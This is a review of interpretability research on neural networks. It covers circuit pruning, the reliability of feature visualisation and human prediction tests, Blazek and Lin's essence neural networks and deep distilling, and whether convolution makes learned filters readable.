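Network dissection can label a unit "car" without explaining how the network detects cars. To explain that, researchers have to examine the weights, using descriptions of the earlier units. The best-known example is in *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. As Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) summarise it in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, three kernels connect a car unit in InceptionV1 to units for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer. The kernels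 show where each part should be. The window kernel has its positive weights near the top, and the wheel kernel has them near the bottom. These deep weights are readable because researchers know what each kernel's input channel responds to.

Hamblin and colleagues raise two objections to this kind of explanation. It leaves out all the other connections into the car unit without showing that they are unimportant, and it doesn't explain how the network detects a wheel. Their own method starts from one feature and works back to the pixels. It scores every kernel that can affect the feature f:

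score = average of |a · ∂f/∂a| over all positions

Here a is the kernel's output at one position and ∂f/∂a is how fast the feature changes with it. Even a kernel with large weights scores zero if the feature doesn't depend on its output. The method adds up each kernel's scores over 2,000 images, keeps the highest-scoring kernels and deletes the rest, without retraining. The remaining kernels form the circuit, which is good if its output for those images still correlates with the original feature.

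In four types of convolutional network, these scores picked better circuits than the size of the weights did. Of the 12,864 kernels leading to one unit in AlexNet's third layer, 13 were enough to follow its activity closely, which is few enough to draw in one diagram with every weight included. The strongest path showed that the unit mainly responds to a magenta dot on the right of its receptive field. An artificial image optimised to excite the unit had suggested something far more complicated.

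Some features are more complex than this. When the researchers extracted circuits for all 896 units in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, some still worked with only 0.1% of their kernels, while others degraded when many more remained. The researchers also scored circuits on the same images they had used to choose the kernels. Drori's experiments show why new images would be a better test, although a method that only ranks kernels is less able to produce a spurious circuit than one that trains a switch for each node.

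The method can also help with polysemantic units. One AlexNet unit responded to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders, which could mean that the two share a visual pattern, as Cammarata now argues for cats and cars. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit from the terrier images and another from the cylinder images. Each circuit preserved the unit's response to its own images at levels of pruning where the response to the other images had faded, and the circuits shared kernels mainly in the first layer. As a control, they split the mixed images at random, and the two circuits were nearly the same. The unit therefore seems to combine separate computations. Running the same test on InceptionV1's cat and car unit would be more informative than further argument about what the pictures have in common.

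### Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation produces artificial images like the one that misled viewers about the magenta dot. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's activity. The resulting images can be striking, and they contain only what activates the unit, whereas a photograph of a feather usually includes the rest of the bird.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes these images in the same way as photographs. They made one for each class in the last layer of InceptionV1. If the image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity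 between photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything without noticeably changing how the network handles photographs. Few people would have a reason to do this, but the possibility rules out feature visualisation as a way for an outsider to audit a network.

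The problem arises because knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its other values. For example, a linear neuron with two input pixels, no bias and weights (0.9, 0.1) has its highest output, 1, when both pixels are white and its lowest, 0, when both are black. The same is true of a neuron with weights (0.1, 0.9). Yet if only the first pixel is white, the first neuron outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. The neurons can be distinguished by their weights, but not by their best and worst images. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for much broader families of functions, including neural networks. Without further knowledge of a unit, seeing its extreme images doesn't even guarantee that someone can predict whether a new image will bring its output closer to the maximum or the minimum.

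They still consider the method useful for exploration if researchers combine it with other evidence. The proofs concern what an image can guarantee, so an artificial image may well suggest a correct description, but researchers must then test that description separately.

### Tests on people

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can predict a unit's behaviour. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that would activate it more, without having to describe the feature in words. In one condition the 18 examples were photographs, and in the other they were feature visualisations.

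The study covered 767 units from nine image models, with about 84 from each. The oldest model, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, a ConvNeXt, has 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When the examples were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Guessing would give 50%, so participants would score 80% if they knew the answer in 60% of the trials and guessed in the rest. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs in every model tested with both. Scores were no higher for larger models or for models trained on more data. Participants scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, though the study found no difference between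 models large enough to matter in practice.

ConvNeXt's units were not easier for people to predict, even though its kernels are among the most readable of any network, with over 95% classified in the tiny version. This fits the view that kernel shapes explain little about deep features, but it isn't a direct test, because the two studies used different sizes of ConvNeXt and measured different things.

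The scores also differ from the results of network dissection, which ranked ResNet well above GoogLeNet. Ranking by number of concepts favors networks with many units, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues sampled about the same number of units from each model and averaged their scores. The average is the better measure of how hard a typical unit is to understand.

Even 80% overstates what people understood, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. The researchers repeated the experiment on two ResNets with less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, the stronger photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of images would. Scores fell sharply, and they were close to chance when the examples were feature visualisations. The researchers checked whether the less extreme photographs might reflect a different type of behaviour from the most extreme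 ones, but the units' activity tapered off smoothly, without a separate group of very strong responses.

This weakness probably affects network dissection too, since it uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. A label may describe what activates a unit most strongly but poorly describe its ordinary responses, which the next layer also receives.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and people's scores. They had expected that units active on few images might be easier to understand, because they would respond to something more specific. In most models, a layer's depth did not predict people's scores either, although in the two trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to understand than early ones.

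### Testing descriptions automatically

Experiments with human participants are too expensive to run on whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic tests that agree with human judgements.

Language models can now write the descriptions and computers can score them, as in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's tests of single weights in transformers. This makes it practical to test far more descriptions than people could.

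A convolutional network needs a test on the same scale, using new images from the whole range of a unit's activity, because people's understanding broke down just below the top of that range. Deleting the unit would then test its role in the network. Researchers could apply this test to both Blazek and Lin's features and those of a gradient-trained network, using the same program to write the descriptions.

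## Essence neural networks and their claim to explainable weights

Blazek and Lin decide what each neuron of an essence neural network (ENN) is for before they compute its weights. They took the idea from Aristotle, who defined a thing by its wider kind and by what sets it apart from others of that kind. In their example, a network sorts produce into fruit and vegetables. Each neuron in the first layer measures the difference between one fruit and one vegetable, and later neurons combine these comparisons to recognise first an apple and then a fruit. *Explainable neural networks that simulate reasoning* (2021), the journal version of their 2020 preprint, describes the processing in such networks as "intrinsically explainable".

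### Separating two images

The weights come from linear support vector machines (SVMs), a standard way to draw a boundary between two groups of examples. Many boundaries may separate the groups, and an SVM picks the one that leaves the widest gap. If examples x in the first group have the label y = +1 and those in the second have y = −1, the SVM finds the smallest weights w, with a bias b, for which

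y(w · x + b) ≥ 1 for every example

Here w · x is the weighted sum. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

With the pixels of a 2×2 image listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, (1, 0, 1, 0) is an image with a white left column and (1, 1, 0, 0) is one with a white top row. The SVM that separates the two has weights (0, −1, 1, 0) and a bias of 0, so the column image scores 1 and the row image scores −1.

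Anyone who knows which two images the neuron compares can read these weights. A white pixel at the bottom left is evidence for the column, and one at the top right is evidence for the row. The top left pixel has no weight because it is white in both images. The weights show the difference between the images, so they don't look like either one.

The explanation also holds only for that pair. The bottom row, (0, 0, 1, 1), gets a total of 1 too, so this neuron is not a detector of vertical lines.

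Real groups of images often overlap. The SVM then allows some errors but charges for them, by minimising

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b))

where C sets the price of an error. The first term is the L2 penalty from the section on sparsity. The resulting weights are always a weighted sum of training examples, with plus signs for one group and minus signs for the other, and only examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it contribute. (These are the support vectors.) A pixel that is black in every training image therefore gets a weight of exactly zero.

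### From clusters to a network

Building an essence neural network (ENN) starts with clustering the training images within each class. The method repeatedly merges the most similar groups until the desired number remains. Blazek and Lin call these groups subconcepts. For instance, upright and slanted 1s might form two subconcepts of the digit 1. Compact clusters are easier to separate with a flat boundary than whole classes are.

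The method then computes an SVM for every pair of subconcepts from different classes. Each SVM becomes a first-layer neuron, called a differentia neuron, with a sigmoid nonlinearity. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by a constant makes its response steeper, and a very large constant makes its output practically 0 or 1.

A second round of SVMs takes the differentia neurons' outputs as input and separates each subconcept from the other classes. During this round, the method drops the least important differentia neurons until the gap becomes too narrow or errors increase. Finally, one output neuron per class combines that class's subconcepts. Gradient descent adjusts this final layer and a scaling constant for the layer before it, but in the fully connected MNIST network the final layer has only 600 of about 333,000 weights.

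The 2×2 images show how the layers fit together. Suppose the training set contains both columns and both rows, and each line is its own subconcept. There are then four differentia neurons, one for each pair of a column and a row. Two of them compare the left column with the top row and with the bottom row. With a very large multiplier, both output 1 for the left column, and at most one of them does so for any other line. A subconcept neuron that adds the two outputs and has a bias of −1.5 is therefore positive only for the left column, and not for the bottom row, which the first neuron misclassified. The output for "vertical" is on if the left-column neuron or the right-column neuron is on.

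The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of classes. The MNIST network has 60 subconcepts, six for each digit, which make 1,620 pairs from different classes. Pruning left 394 differentia neurons. Six subconcepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would make about 18 million pairs before pruning. Blazek and Lin's image experiments all use small greyscale images with two or ten classes, so they give little idea of how readable a large ENN would be.

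### Filters from clusters of windows

For the convolutional version, the method cuts small windows out of the training images at random. It uses the k-means algorithm to sort them into one cluster per filter, then averages each cluster. For each average, it computes an SVM that separates that average from all the others, and uses the SVM's weights as a filter. After a max-pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 window, the method makes a second set of filters from the pooled outputs in the same way. The output of the second pooling step goes into an ordinary ENN.

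Because the k-means step does not use the labels, a filter represents a common kind of window, such as a pen stroke at a certain angle, whether or not that stroke helps tell digits apart. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts filters only to reduce errors on the labels.

### Accuracy

For each ENN, Blazek and Lin trained a network with the same layers by gradient descent. The table gives the errors on new images. In the rectangle task, the networks decide whether a rectangle is horizontal or vertical, and in the shape task, they decide whether a shape is convex, meaning it has no dents.

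| Task | Filters | Differentia neurons | Error, gradient training | Error, ENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | none | 201 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Convex shapes | none | 311 | 7.06% | 6.93% |
| MNIST | none | 394 | 1.62% | 2.73% |
| MNIST | 6, then 16 (5×5) | 127 | 1.03% | 2.35% |
| MNIST | 32, then 64 (3×3) | 3,167 | 0.93% | 0.86% |

The smaller ENNs did worse on MNIST than their gradient-trained counterparts, although Blazek and Lin call the two methods comparable. On the 10,000 test images, the fully connected ENN made 273 mistakes and the gradient-trained network 162. The small convolutional ENN made more than twice as many mistakes as its counterpart. The large one made seven fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. It is also a much bigger network, because Blazek and Lin skipped pruning and kept all 3,167 differentia neurons.

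These figures matter for explainability because the filters that Blazek and Lin show come from the small convolutional network. If gradient training at that size gets its lower error by using finer and messier patterns, some of the difference in readability is a trade-off for accuracy. The large network would allow a better comparison.

### The pictures of first-layer weights

In Blazek and Lin's pictures of the fully connected MNIST network, a differentia neuron has positive weights on pixels typical of one subconcept and negative weights on pixels typical of the other. They describe the gradient-trained neurons as showing "little to no intelligible structure". This description is probably fair for the neurons they show, and it agrees with the almost random pictures that 3Blue1Brown got from a small digit network.

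The choice of neurons is a problem, though. The figure shows ENN neurons that separate certain pairs of subconcepts, alongside the gradient-trained neurons that separate the same pairs best. This favours the gradient-trained network in one respect, since those neurons have the best chance of resembling the ENN's. But gradient descent did not use the ENN's clusters, so there was no reason for its neurons to be organised around them. A neuron that detects the closed loop in 6s, 8s and 9s could be perfectly readable and still separate none of the chosen pairs well. A random sample from each network would have avoided this problem.

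Some of the mess in the gradient-trained weights may also come from training without a weight penalty. SVMs include an L2 penalty, but Blazek and Lin mention none for their gradient training, which they describe as using a standard optimiser with default settings and a standard loss. A fairer baseline would add weight decay, which would also shrink the leftover random weights on pixels that are always black.

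Changing the loss can also make weights more readable. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two networks that connect the 784 pixels of an MNIST image directly to ten outputs. One used cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and the other a new loss designed to draw each output's weights towards the centre of its class. The first labelled 92.50% of new images correctly and the second 92.49%. With the new loss, the weights of each output looked like the digit it stands for, and most weights near the edge of the image were almost exactly zero. This shows that gradient descent can produce readable weights with almost the same accuracy when the loss is suitable. However, these networks have no hidden neurons, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the neurons in Blazek and Lin's figure.

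### What a neuron is for and what it does

Besides showing pictures, Blazek and Lin call ENNs explainable by construction, because the method creates every neuron to separate two known things. This is the strongest part of their claim, but later layers may use a neuron for something other than its stated purpose.

The algorithm allows a differentia neuron to be used for subconcepts it wasn't built to compare. During pruning, each subconcept can draw only on its own comparisons. Afterwards, the algorithm recomputes the subconcept neurons with access to every differentia neuron in the network. A neuron built to separate a cluster of 3s from a cluster of 8s can then help to recognise 5s, so the label "3 or 8" would describe only part of its role. Blazek and Lin don't report how much of each subconcept neuron's weight goes to its own comparisons, which would show how often this happens.

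Blazek and Lin recorded every neuron's output for 350 test images. The subconcept neurons were selective, with few active on any one image. The differentia neurons had what Blazek and Lin call a distributed pattern, in which many neurons respond to images of many kinds. This is expected, because a neuron that compares 3s with 8s still outputs something when it receives a 5, and that output can't be predicted from the neuron's purpose. The 2×2 neuron that responds to the bottom row has the same problem.

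One experiment does use what the neurons mean. When two classes get similar probabilities, a modified ENN raises or lowers the biases of all its subconcept neurons together, making them less or more strict, to get a clearer answer. Blazek and Lin found that this often improved accuracy, especially after training on few images. The result is some evidence that the subconcept layer works as described, but it tests the layer as a whole, not the description of any one neuron.

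### Sparse and modular by design

Each subconcept neuron in the MNIST network could use all 394 differentia neurons, but Blazek and Lin observed that it relied on "only a handful". They support this with pictures of the weight tables and plots showing that the distribution of the ENN's weights has fat tails. They give no Gini index, Hoyer score or other measure of concentration, so a reader can't tell how sparse the weights are. Fat tails alone are weak evidence, because Fortuin and colleagues also found them in gradient-trained MNIST networks.

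A rough calculation suggests that the weights are probably concentrated. Every differentia neuron compares two subconcepts. With 394 such neurons and 60 subconcepts, each subconcept takes part in about 13 comparisons on average (2 × 394/60). If a subconcept neuron used only those 13, with equal weights, its Hoyer score would be 0.86, compared with about 0.21 for random Gaussian weights. The other 381 neurons compare pairs that don't include this subconcept, so there is little reason to give them large weights. The sparsity would then result from how the method creates neurons and tell us little about digits.

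In some versions, the designers build in the sparsity directly. One option for the final layer is to connect each subconcept only to its own class. In the MNIST network, this would set 540 of the layer's 600 weights to zero before gradient descent adjusts them.

The main evidence for modularity is a lesion test. Blazek and Lin deleted the second-layer neurons one by one and recorded accuracy on each digit. The ENN lost one digit after another, while the gradient-trained network lost accuracy on the digits haphazardly. The order of the deletions contributes to this pattern. Blazek and Lin put neurons with similar outputs next to each other, reasoning that such neurons probably lie close together in a brain. Subconcept neurons for the same digit tend to respond to the same images, so the test usually removes most of one digit's neurons before it reaches the next digit's. If the neurons had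 been deleted in a random order, accuracy on all ten digits would probably have declined together.

The comparison is still informative because both networks went through the same procedure and only the ENN broke down digit by digit. Its second layer does have separate neurons for separate digits, which is a useful form of functional modularity. But the method used the labels to create each of those neurons for one digit. Blazek and Lin call the modularity the "expected consequence of the ENN model", but they also say that it arises without anyone purposely designing it. The second statement is hard to accept for a network whose builder assigns every neuron to a class. They also say that this is the first such case to their knowledge, but Filan and colleagues reported some modularity in gradient-trained networks the same year.

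It is less clear whether an ENN is structurally modular. Blazek and Lin don't calculate an n-cut or compare the network with shuffled copies, and the design works partly against separate groups. A differentia neuron that compares 3s with 8s should have a strong weight to a subconcept of each, so if it belongs to the group for 3s, one of its two strong connections leaves the group. In an idealised network where every differentia neuron has two equal connections of this kind, a random step between the first two layers leaves its group half the time. With ten random groups, it would leave about 90% of the time, so the network would probably be more modular than its shuffled copies. Its groups would still be far from separate, because telling digits apart requires comparing them.

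The lesion test also left out the first layer, which holds over 90% of the weights. Deleting a single differentia neuron should mainly cause confusion between the two subconcepts it compares. This prediction is precise and easy to check, and checking it would be the most direct test of whether the neurons work as designed.

### The convolutional filters

The only evidence that the convolutional ENN learns more explainable features is one figure. It shows all six of the small network's first-layer filters and eight of its 16 second-layer filters, next to filters from the gradient-trained network. According to the caption, the ENN "seems to have more regular and interpretable filters". Nobody scored the filters, and no one outside the project tried to interpret them.

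The figure also shows what each filter responds to. Blazek and Lin averaged the test-image windows on each side of the filter's boundary, giving more weight to windows where the filter's output was further from 0.5. These averages look clearer for the ENN, particularly on the positive side.

Building the filters from k-means cluster averages largely explains both observations. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its examples, which here are the cluster averages, so each first-layer filter is a mixture of the same six average windows. Averages over many windows are smooth, so mixtures of them tend to look regular, whether or not this helps the network. The windows on the positive side of a filter resemble one cluster, so their average response picture is close to that cluster's average. All other windows fall on the negative side, and averaging them produces a blur.

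This makes the look of the filters poor evidence of what the network has learned, though it matters less in the second layer, where reading a filter depends on the descriptions of the first-layer filters, as in any convolutional network. The filters are still readable. If a filter separates one kind of stroke from five others, a person who sees the six averages knows exactly what it is for, and nothing similar exists for a gradient-trained filter.

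A small experiment would be far more convincing than the figure. It could mix unlabelled filters from both networks and give people a prediction test like that of Zimmermann and colleagues, with image windows instead of whole photographs. The networks should be equally accurate, and the experiment should cover more than one training run. Even if the ENN did clearly better, the result would only favour one training method over another, because both networks in the figure are convolutional.

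### Reading a whole network as a rule

The best evidence for explainable weights comes from tasks much simpler than MNIST. In one, Blazek and Lin trained an ENN on 56 images to tell vertical from horizontal lines. There was one image for each column and row of a 28×28 grid. They used a large multiplier, which makes every neuron output 0 or 1, or 0.5 for a tie. They call such networks symbolic.

This network is the 2×2 example on a larger scale. It has 56 subconcepts, one for each training image, and 28 × 28 = 784 differentia neurons, each of which compares one column with one row. The weights of each differentia neuron form a red column and a blue row, with a gap where they cross. The network has 658,672 weights, but their pattern is so regular that Blazek and Lin could write the network as a short program. In effect, a column counts as present if it has more white pixels than every row,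 and a row counts as present if it has more than every column. The answer is "vertical" if more columns than rows are present.

A reader can use this rule to predict how the network will classify lines that were not in its training data. For example, a steep diagonal line ten pixels high and five wide has two white pixels in each of its columns and one in each of its rows. Every column has more white pixels than any row, so the network should classify the line as vertical. The network classified every test image correctly, including short lines, diagonals and the outlines of boxes. The gradient-trained network misclassified 7.3% of the short lines, 31.7% of the diagonals and 32.8% of the boxes, and a search over other layer sizes found no gradient-trained network that generalised perfectly.

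Blazek and Lin also started gradient descent from the ENN's weights with a little random noise added. When the noise exceeded 1% of the average weight, training no longer produced a network that was perfect on the diagonals. For the boxes, the limit was 3%. Both networks have the same architecture, so the readable solution was always in the space that gradient descent searched.

Two further tasks gave similar results. In the travelling salesman problem, a network plans a short route through ten cities. The ENN trained on 90 examples in which only one unvisited city was left, at distance zero. On 5,000 full maps it then did exactly as well as the rule "go to the nearest unvisited city", while the gradient-trained network's routes were on average 2.04 units longer, on a map one unit wide. In the other task, the ENN built decision trees about as well as a standard algorithm. Blazek and Lin built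 some of the tidy structure into these networks themselves. For the travelling salesman problem, they allowed each subconcept neuron to use only its own comparisons and set the first version of the output weights by hand.

The programs in the preprint are also not exact translations. The one for line orientation describes the network well, but it looks up column n of an image whose columns are numbered from 0 to n − 1, so a person has to correct it before it will run.

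### Deep distilling

In *Deep Distilling*, Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin (2021) automated this translation. Their program takes the weights of a symbolic ENN, groups neurons with related patterns of connections, and writes a loop for each group. The result is ordinary computer code equivalent to the network. A journal version followed in 2024.

Code that is equivalent to a network gives the network's answer on every input, whereas a picture of a filter or a label for a neuron may be wrong about most inputs. But equivalence alone doesn't explain a network, since a program that lists all the weights and multiplies them out is also equivalent. Deep distilling is valuable because its code is short. Blazek and colleagues report that the code is generally orders of magnitude more compact than the network.

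One test used cellular automata, grids of cells that change state in steps according to fixed rules. In the usual version with 256 rule sets, each cell is either on or off, and its next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule set gives the next state for each pattern, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rule sets. According to UT Southwestern's *UTSW team's new AI method may lead to 'automated scientists'* (2024), the method saw grids from only 16 rule sets and produced a single algorithm that was correct for all 256. A short program can do this by looking up the current pattern in the rule set's list of next states.

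In a harder version of the line task, the distilled code also judged the orientation of zigzags, dotted lines, patterns with several lines and shapes made of boxes, after training on only a few images of straight lines. In another task, MAXSAT, the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical conditions as possible. No known fast method always finds the best answer. Blazek and colleagues report that on problems that are ambiguous or too hard to solve exactly, the distilled rules resemble algorithms designed by people and do as well or better.

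In the workshop talk *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks*, Lin adds that the method derives code from the network's weights, whereas many programs that write code from examples search through a library of logical functions. The code's size and form can therefore follow the network's.

The main limit of deep distilling is that it needs symbolic neurons. The neurons in the MNIST networks have graded outputs, and their weights come from messy clusters of handwriting, so the weights are unlikely to repeat in patterns that can be written as a loop in code. The tasks that worked also have short rules to discover, whereas no short rule is known for recognising a handwritten 4, and one may not exist. Deep distilling therefore supports the claim that some ENNs have fully explainable weights, but not for the image networks about which Blazek and Lin first made that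 claim.

### Other networks that became code

Researchers have also turned networks other than ENNs into programs. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) starts from black-box recurrent networks that have learned an algorithm. Its method, MIPS, simplifies the trained network without making it less accurate. If the inputs are discrete, such as words or whole numbers, the network's activity can take only certain values, and look-up tables can describe everything it does. MIPS then looks for whole numbers or bits that those values represent and writes the relations between them as Python code. Like deep distilling, it works on tasks with an exact rule, which suggests that whether a network can be turned into a program depends at least as much on the kind of task as on how the network was made.

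*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives perhaps the clearest demonstration that weights built for a purpose can be read. In the study, language models wrote the weights of small networks that play the video game Breakout, without training them. The two networks that played well, written by the language models Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, used 4% and 6% of their weights, with typical sizes of 10 and 30. A network trained by a standard gradient method used nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08.

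The researchers then asked language models to translate Astra's network back into Python. The models received the weights, the architecture, the rules of the game and a description of the inputs and outputs, but they were not allowed to run the network or simulate the game. GPT-5.6 Sol's code matched Astra's network in every game state, even though the model could not write a strong Breakout network itself.

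This is a stricter test of readable weights than Blazek and Lin's figures, because the reader had no access to the plan behind the weights and the code could have been wrong. A person or a language model could do a similar test on an MNIST ENN. Given the weights without the clusters or neuron names, they would describe what each neuron separates and predict the network's output on new digits. They would do the same for the gradient-trained network.

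No one outside Lin's laboratory seems to have replicated the MNIST results, and all the ENN experiments described above come from that laboratory. *Distilling data into code* (Bakarji, 2024) is an outsider's commentary on deep distilling and does not repeat the experiments. The laboratory's released code for the line and MAXSAT tasks starts from precomputed ENN weights, so outsiders can check the translation into code more easily than the training that made the weights readable.

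## Whether convolution itself makes features more explainable

To find out what convolution itself contributes, one has to compare convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which Blazek and Lin's filter figure does not do. The case for convolution has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A filter covers a small window, so a person can view all its weights at once.
2. Weight sharing gives a filter many more examples to learn from than a fully connected neuron gets.
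3. The filters that convolutional networks learn match known patterns, such as edges.
4. Fully connected networks trained on the same images do not learn such patterns.
5. Therefore, the convolutional architecture causes the patterns.

### Small windows

The 784 weights of a fully connected MNIST neuron also fit in one picture, and the line detector from the first section is easy to recognise at that size. Pictures from trained fully connected networks are usually too noisy to read easily. A small window fixes the weights outside it at zero, which removes their noise. The weights inside can be as noisy as before, and a filter with random weights is as easy to view as a trained one.

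Filters in deeper layers have many weights. A 3×3 filter with 256 input channels, for example, has 2,304, about three times as many as the MNIST neuron.

A small window can also make a feature harder to see. A 5×5 filter can't show a whole wheel 20 pixels wide, so the network has to assemble the wheel over several layers, and a reader has to trace it through those layers. A fully connected neuron could in principle show the whole wheel in one picture, though only at one position.

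### Shared weights

The gradient shows where the extra examples come from. If δ(i, j) is how fast the loss rises with the filter's total at position (i, j), then

∂loss/∂w(a, c) = Σᵢⱼ δ(i, j) · x(i + a, j + c)

Each weight is therefore trained on every position at once. A 5×5 filter fits into an MNIST image in 576 positions, so one pass through the 60,000 training images gives it about 35 million windows, compared with 60,000 images for a fully connected neuron. If the windows were independent, averaging over 576 of them would make random noise 24 times smaller (√576). The real gain must be smaller, because neighbouring windows share 20 of their 25 pixels.

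Nobody seems to have measured how much weight sharing adds to readability, but Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, measured how much it adds to accuracy. Neyshabur started with a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a deep one with eight, then removed weight sharing from each, and finally locality as well. The table gives accuracy on new images after 4,000 passes through the training data. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

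| Version | Shallow, CIFAR-10 | Deep, CIFAR-10 | Shallow, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.1% | 89.8% | 62.5% |
| Locally connected | 85.9% | 86.1% | 62.0% |
| Fully connected | 78.6% | 63.6% | 51.4% |

In every column, removing locality lowers accuracy far more than removing sharing. On photographs of house numbers, the shallow network was slightly more accurate without sharing (94.0% against 93.4%). High accuracy doesn't require readable filters, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives little reason to think that sharing makes filters clean.

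One clear benefit of weight sharing is that it leaves fewer filters to inspect. Without it, the layer in the first section would have 576 separate filters instead of one.

### Matches with known patterns

First-layer filters trained on photographs resemble Gabor patterns, but only approximately. Neyshabur points out that replacing the first layer with exact Gabor filters makes a network perform worse. The network therefore benefits from the differences, which a label like "edge" leaves out.

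Researchers can list the patterns that a network ought to learn from DNA, which they can't do for photographs. DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to it at short patterns called motifs, and biologists have catalogued many of these. A convolutional filter slides along the string as it would over an image, and its weights show which letters at each position increase its output most.

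In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) made artificial sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five motifs in each, drawn from a set of 12. The networks had to identify which of the 12 were present. Koo and Eddy varied the length of the first-layer filters and the size of the max-pooling window after them, then compared the 30 first-layer filters with the 12 planted motifs and with a catalogue of known motifs.

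In the table, AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a sequence with a motif than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Filter length | Pooling window | AUC | Filters matching any catalogued motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 19 | 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 19 | 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 19 | 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |
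| 9 | 4 | 0.954 | 26% | 3% |
| 9 | 25 | 0.958 | 99% | 98% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.968 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 0.648 | 16% | 0% |

Convolution alone is not enough to make filters readable. All eight networks are convolutional, and seven of them are about equally accurate, but the share of filters that show a planted motif ranges from none to nearly all.

Pooling determines what later layers can put together. Suppose one filter has learned GTG and another CAC. With a small pooling window, the second layer receives the approximate position of each, so it can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. The network can be accurate without any filter that shows a whole motif, and training doesn't push the partial filters to become whole ones. With a window of 20 letters, both orders can give the second layer the same input, so the network can reduce its errors only if its first-layer filters learn whole motifs. Filters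 three letters long are too short to do this, so a network that combines them with a large window mostly fails.

The fourth column shows that matching filters with a catalogue can be misleading. In the network with a pooling window of 2, about a quarter of the filters matched some known motif, but fewer than one in 100 matched a motif in the data. A big enough catalogue contains something similar to almost any filter. The same problem could arise with image filters, where nobody knows which patterns are right.

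Koo and Eddy also tried using more filters than the task needed. When they raised the number from 30 to 120 in the network with a window of 25, the share that matched a planted motif fell from 98% to 89%. They suggest that some filters start closer to a motif, learn it first and remove most of the errors, so the others get almost no gradient before they have finished learning. They report that the effect of pooling also holds for real DNA.

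Pooling affects weights in image networks too. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. To make the stripes visible, they reduced each unit's many incoming channels to three and drew them as red, green and blue. AlexNet is also convolutional but has no stripes.

Most of these networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over the whole image, discarding all information about position. The researchers think the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise remove. When they trained networks on photographs rotated 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical. When they removed the pooling, the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1, ResNet50 and a simplified network, but not from VGG19.

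These experiments are good evidence that a design choice can cause a pattern in the weights. But the stripes explain little about individual features, because units throughout the layer have them, whatever else those units respond to.

### Local weights without convolution

Small fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way often lack such patterns, but there are several exceptions.

After ordinary training, the first-layer weights of Neyshabur's fully connected network were dense, but weights on neighbouring pixels tended to have similar values. Neyshabur then trained the network with β-lasso, a modified L1 penalty. After each step of gradient descent, β-lasso sets to zero every weight whose magnitude is below βλ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.0001 and β = 50, any weight between −0.005 and 0.005 becomes zero. Ordinary L1 training often does not produce these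 exact zeros.

The surviving weights lay close together in the image, and the first layer had fewer of them than the first layer of the locally connected version. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, almost as high as with locality built in. The method uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so the locality must have come from the images.

However, localised weights are not always readable. Neyshabur's filters looked like a sparse sample of the pixels in a small area, probably because adjacent pixels contain almost the same information. A person might find these scattered dots harder to name than an edge.

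Pruning can produce more familiar shapes. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. They pruned it in repeated rounds, resetting and retraining the remaining weights each time, as Frankle and Bau did. By the time 99% of the weights were gone, accuracy had risen from under 9% to over 12%, and first-layer neurons had an average of about 31 of their 3,072 weights left.

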